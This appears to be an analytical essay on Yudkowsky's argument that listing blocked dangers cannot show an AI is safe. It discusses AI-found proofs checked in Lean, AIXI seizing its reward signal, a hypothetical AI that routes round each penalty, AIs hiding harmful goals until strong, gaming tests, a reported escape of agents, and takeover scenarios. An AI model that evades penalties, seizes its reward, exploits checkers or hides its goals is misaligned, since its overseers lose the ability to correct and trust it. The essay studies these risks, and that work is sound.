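AI has since helped to prove the theorem in Alice's example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

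Almost nobody could have recognised the proof by reading it. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and says that he has not mastered large parts of the argument (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He chose not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The length was partly an accident of how he and Claude had found the proof. Five days later, another team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

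On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture found by one of its models. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is impractical to get even slightly better approximations than the standard methods give. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She said the proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness", though she thought there might be another proof using a code she considered more natural. A leading expert had not foreseen this strategy, and Lean could check the proof before anyone understood it.

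Both proofs support Christiano's side of the argument, at least in mathematics, but that support depends on the checker being reliable. Earlier bugs in Lean let through proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers, including two formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

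Neither model was sealed as Alice required. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes the work with Claude as repeated and guided by an expert, meaning Alpöge read what it wrote and replied. Moshkovitz said the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, and she asked an AI model to explain part of it. Mathematicians could have learned that the theorems were true from a checker that output a single 1, but they also want to know why, and finding out requires the kind of contact that Alice's design excludes.

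In November 2026, Yudkowsky was concerned about the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rather than the result, which Bob might still say won't save the world. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as expecting those methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

Many important plans can't be tested so definitively. Lean's mathematical library contained an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released his proof, so volunteers could confirm that he had proved that statement and not a subtly different one. But if an AI system proposed a new tax system or an engineered microbe, there would be no agreed formal definition of "safe" to check it against, and people would have to judge the plan using what they already knew about economics or biology.

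## Whether a safety argument can rest on a list of dangers

Without a formal definition of "safe", people often defend a system by listing the ways it could cause harm and explaining what prevents each one. Yudkowsky's ideas about uncontainability give a reason to distrust this kind of list-based safety argument. As premises, the reasoning is:

1. The agent is more capable than we are.
2. It acts in a rich domain, such as the real world.
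3. It searches for outcomes we don't want.
4. A list blocks only the strategies we thought of.

Therefore, blocking every strategy on the list doesn't show that the agent is safe.

If a farmer repairs 99 of a fence's 100 panels and overlooks one, a cow that leans on a panel at random has a 1% chance of getting out, but a prisoner who tries every panel will escape. The repairs protect well against the cow but not against the prisoner, because the prisoner is looking for the gap.

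The conclusion is only about what the list proves, so it doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. The overlooked panel might be sound, or the agent might not want to leave. A list can also reduce the danger without removing it, since an agent without easy options may need a slower plan that people have time to notice. The argument doesn't strictly need its first premise, because a less capable agent can still find a gap that people missed.

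### Whether the agent would want something harmful

The premise about the agent's goals needs its own argument, because an agent can have many strategies we can't foresee and no reason to use the harmful ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) treats this question separately in a six-premise argument. Carlsmith gave a 40% probability that capable AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Multiplying this by his figures for the other five premises gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Changing only the 40% to 80% would have doubled the original estimate to about 10%.

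One common starting point is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. Christiano (2015) thought 99% confidence in a strong version of the thesis was much too high. Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that a highly intelligent agent with harmful goals could exist, and developers might never build one.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out why developers might still build an AI with harmful goals. They don't know how to specify human goals, and a slightly different goal could conflict badly with human ones. Harmful goals can also be useful for a while. An AI that cared only about a company's revenue might make the company a lot of money before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harmed everyone else. The paper also questions whether small errors would matter so much.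 Image generators learned to draw convincing faces from examples, without anyone writing down that a face needs a nose.

Yudkowsky's central example is AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions will maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and so train it to do what they wanted. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be working as designed, because maximising reward is its only goal. The example shows how a harmless-looking goal can lead an agent to search for something its makers don't want. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, and real AI systems may not pursue a single number so relentlessly.

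### Patching an AI that wants to make people happy

If an agent has the wrong goal, its developers may try to forbid the bad behaviour they notice. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 points for giving anyone heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to design a new one.

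The programmers then forbid the AI to force drugs on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they forbid that too, it considers paying humans to give people heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to the garbage and the problem seems solved. But the AI keeps improving until the programmers can no longer change its goals against its will. It then discovers that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

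Each patch fails because it lowers the score of only one strategy. Suppose the AI gives heroin 90 points, cocaine 88 and telling jokes 5. A 100-point penalty lowers heroin to −10, so the AI chooses cocaine instead of the jokes the programmers wanted. The AI favoured heroin because it scored highly, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains, and a very similar strategy may score almost as highly and be just as dangerous.

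This pattern is likely when the AI is searching for ways to achieve a goal, the domain is too rich for its programmers to describe every nearby alternative, and they can't define exactly what they value. In logical tic-tac-toe, programmers could forbid the centre square and know that no other square was a disguised version of it. Chess is too rich for anyone to list all the good moves, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need to keep patching the program's definition of winning.

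People do something similar when a government closes a tax loophole and their accountants find another just outside the new rule. Patches to the Go program KataGo also left gaps, but attackers searched for those gaps, and the problem wasn't KataGo's own goal.

Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. New options are then forbidden until people approve them, whereas a list of prohibitions would allow them by default. The permitted categories have to be narrow, though, because one like "make people feel better" would allow most of the strategies in the story.

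Christiano agreed with much of this in a comment below the entry, including that the patches would fail, but doubted that anyone would build such an AI. He thought a design that maximised a simple goal and relied on improvised penalties looked "totally doomed", so he expected sensible developers to try something else. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's preferred alternative, an agent that takes actions its overseers would approve of, would probably end up searching for a maximum too, and so would need similar patches.

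### Bridges and passwords

An engineer building a bridge has to find a design that stands up, while someone designing a secure computer system has to find one that survives every attack its opponents can think of. Arbital uses the notation of mathematical logic to give the first task the form "there is a design that works" and the second the form "there is a design such that, for all attacks, the attack fails". A system that has survived every attack so far might still fail against the next one.

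The contrast is less sharp because a bridge also has to survive many different storms. But wind isn't aimed at the weakest bolt. Engineers can estimate how often a gust of a given strength will occur and add a margin of safety, which wouldn't help much against someone who knew which bolts to loosen.

Arbital illustrates this with a builder who protects a 20-character password. He puts the computer in a fortress, gives it its own generator and hires bodyguards for the only person who knows the password. He proves mathematically that the program can answer a guess only with "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer then asks how long the program takes to answer. It checks one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly.

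A 20-character password that can contain any of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard has about 4 × 10³⁹ possibilities. An attacker who can measure how long the program takes to answer needs at most 1,900 different guesses, 95 for each character, although they may have to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the program's answers and not their timing.

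Adding protection can even make a system weaker. In 1926 the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector, which sent each signal back through the machine's wheels. This complicated the cipher, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, and codebreakers exploited this weakness.

One commenter who criticised the comparison with security distinguished two problems. Developers might train a system to maximise something and regret getting what they asked for, or they might train it to maximise one thing and get an agent that wants something else. The critic thought it reasonable to assume that the system might maximise very well in the first case, but thought Yudkowsky had not shown why the second was like facing an intelligent attacker. Yudkowsky replied that fixing known flaws doesn't show how many remain, and that a sufficiently advanced system with the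 wrong goal might deliberately hide that goal.

The critic also thought that preparing for every possible attack could be the wrong priority. Nobody would use a safety method that made AI a hundred times more expensive to run, however secure it was. On this view, early cryptographers needed to find workable ways to communicate before worrying about every flaw. That is a reasonable way to organise research, but it doesn't make a list of blocked attacks better evidence of safety.

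### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky's alternative is to build an AI that doesn't want to cause harm, and to use barriers only as a backup. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* proposes the Omni Test, which judges a design by what the AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something terrible, only its ignorance or weakness is keeping people safe, and Yudkowsky thinks its developers should treat that as a bug.

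The entry compares this with a rocket program that would crash if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, NASA's engineers wouldn't leave the fault alone. They would conclude that something more general was wrong with the program.

An AI could pass the test without knowing how to use unlimited power well, as long as it failed safely. A plan for developers to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button works only if the AI improves slowly enough for them to react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI detect the gain itself and stop until someone approved it. He still sees a use for physical barriers, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defence, but he thinks people should design the first as if every barrier will fail.

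Christiano raised the case of an AI whose parts keep one another in check. Such a system might be unsafe if one part became all-knowing and the others didn't, but he thought a gap that large was unlikely to arise unnoticed. He also thought developers could say fairly precisely how large a gap would be safe. Yudkowsky answered that the system should detect a growing gap and shut itself down.

A more practical difficulty is that the Omni Test identifies what developers need to know but doesn't give them a way to find out. Nobody can make an AI omnipotent to see what happens, so developers have to predict the result from their understanding of the design. The entry asks why anyone would write a program that wanted to hurt them, but developers don't write the goals of today's AI systems line by line. They train the systems on examples and feedback, and may not know what goals have resulted.

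### The argument in public

Yudkowsky brought these ideas to a wider audience in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argues that people can't tell from an AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect in an enormous world they only partly understand. He also denies that any output could be both safe to use after human checking and powerful enough to save the world. Computer-checked proofs don't refute this, because his claim is about plans for acting in the world.

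*AGI Ruin* also describes one way an AI might kill everyone, which Yudkowsky calls a lower bound. He reasons that if a human can think of a method that works, a superintelligence could use that method or find a better one. If a critic shows that the method wouldn't work, it no longer provides a lower bound, though other methods might still exist.

In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky compared a fight against a hostile superintelligence to the 11th century fighting the 21st. The comparison assumes more than his air-conditioner example, because the other side must also be hostile and have the resources to fight.

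Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", argues that humanity would be defeated even though nobody can say exactly how. The next part of the book tells a detailed story of human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think the ending is easy to predict but the path to it is not, so they offer the story as one possible path.

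That is consistent, just as a novice can be confident of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves. It also means the story can't add much support for the ending. Every extra detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, and readers who find a mistake in it haven't shown that people would win. The story can help someone who doubts that any path to the ending exists, if each step is plausible.

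### Current safety studies

Researchers who study extinction risk still have to start with particular dangers. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American policy research organisation RAND examined three possible routes to extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample. They found that extinction would be very hard to bring about by any of the three routes, but couldn't rule it out.

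One convincing scenario would have refuted RAND's hypothesis, but failing to find one among three routes can't prove it, because there might be a fourth. The study is therefore useful evidence about how difficult those three routes are, but much weaker evidence about the total risk.

AI companies face the same problem when they decide whether to release a model. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. The report examined specific pathways to harm, but it also made general claims about the model's goals and its limited ability to act without being caught. If true, those general claims also cover pathways that nobody listed.

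METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but was concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the evidence about its goals. A second team can find dangers missing from a list and question the general claims meant to cover any dangers both teams missed.

### Whether any evidence could count against the argument

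Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work with AI, criticised the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that theories like Yudkowsky and Soares's are compatible with almost anything we might observe before the predicted catastrophe. They mainly dispute the book's claims about the goals AI systems will have, rather than uncontainability.

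The inference about lists is easier to test than those claims. Someone could refute it for a particular system by showing that the system's domain is narrow or that the list is complete, as people can for logical tic-tac-toe. The objection is stronger against the premise that the agent wants something harmful. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour is weak evidence about what an AI wants.

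Passing a safety test can be weak evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is a 50% chance that an AI is dangerous, and that a safe one would pass your tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous AI would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers your estimate only to 49%. If it would pass half the time, a pass lowers your estimate to 34%. The value of the test depends on how well a dangerous AI could hide its goals, which researchers can investigate separately.

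If bad behaviour is evidence that a system is dangerous, good behaviour must be at least some evidence that it is safe. Yudkowsky made the general point himself in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. People who treat each case of cheating by an AI as evidence for their fears should become a little less worried when a test that could have revealed cheating finds none.

### Learning from weaker systems

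Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also expect AI systems to pass through intermediate stages in which people can see problems and fix them. There is already some evidence that people can see the problems. Developers have caught AI agents cheating in tests, and OpenAI's agents were discovered after they escaped in July 2026, well before any AI could defeat humanity. It is less clear whether people can fix the problems. In the story about happiness, every patch works until the AI thinks of something new, and the programmers could easily mistake a run of successful patches for progress.

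The disagreement is partly about whether fixes will carry over to more capable systems. A fix that changes an AI's goals might carry over, but one that only forbids a particular action probably won't. Yudkowsky also worries that AI abilities may improve too quickly for people to respond. If abilities improve gradually, people will have more chances to discover which kind of fix they have made.

Christiano, who commented on several of these entries, probably wrote the comment mentioned earlier that accuses Yudkowsky of moving between extremely powerful and intermediate systems. The commenter notes that the difficulties Yudkowsky describes often involve agents that still make predictable mistakes, especially about human behaviour. Arbital sometimes describes agents without these weaknesses. An argument that combined the mistakes of the first kind of agent with the power of the second could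 make AI seem more dangerous than either kind would be.

A single system could have both, however. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that is brilliant at designing technology but whose makers have forbidden it to model human minds in detail. It might be uncontainable in engineering and still misunderstand what people want. Anyone who uses the inference about lists should therefore say which abilities they think the system has, instead of just calling it smarter than us. Christiano recommended designing controls that work across a wide range of abilities.

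### Does the argument prove too much?

Patients trust surgeons without being able to list everything a surgeon could do to them under anaesthetic. They have good reasons to think that surgeons want to help them, and hospitals and courts can usually deal with those who don't. If an incomplete list of dangers were enough to make an agent too dangerous, we could hardly trust anyone with more expertise than ourselves. An incomplete list becomes worrying when people lack comparable reasons to trust an AI.

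The objection is more serious when applied to Yudkowsky's own proposal. If people can't foresee every way a barrier might fail, they presumably can't foresee every way an attempt to build a well-meaning AI might fail either. Arbital accepts this and advises researchers to presume that every idea, including their own, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

Working on what the AI wants still has an advantage. If the developers succeed, the AI won't be looking for the mistakes that remain, and those mistakes become more like faults in a bridge. But the developers need to know they have succeeded. An AI with other goals might imitate a well-meaning one, so a list of tests it has passed would have much the same weakness as a list of dangers the developers have blocked. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have a way round this, and in their book they call for an international halt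 to the development of superintelligence.
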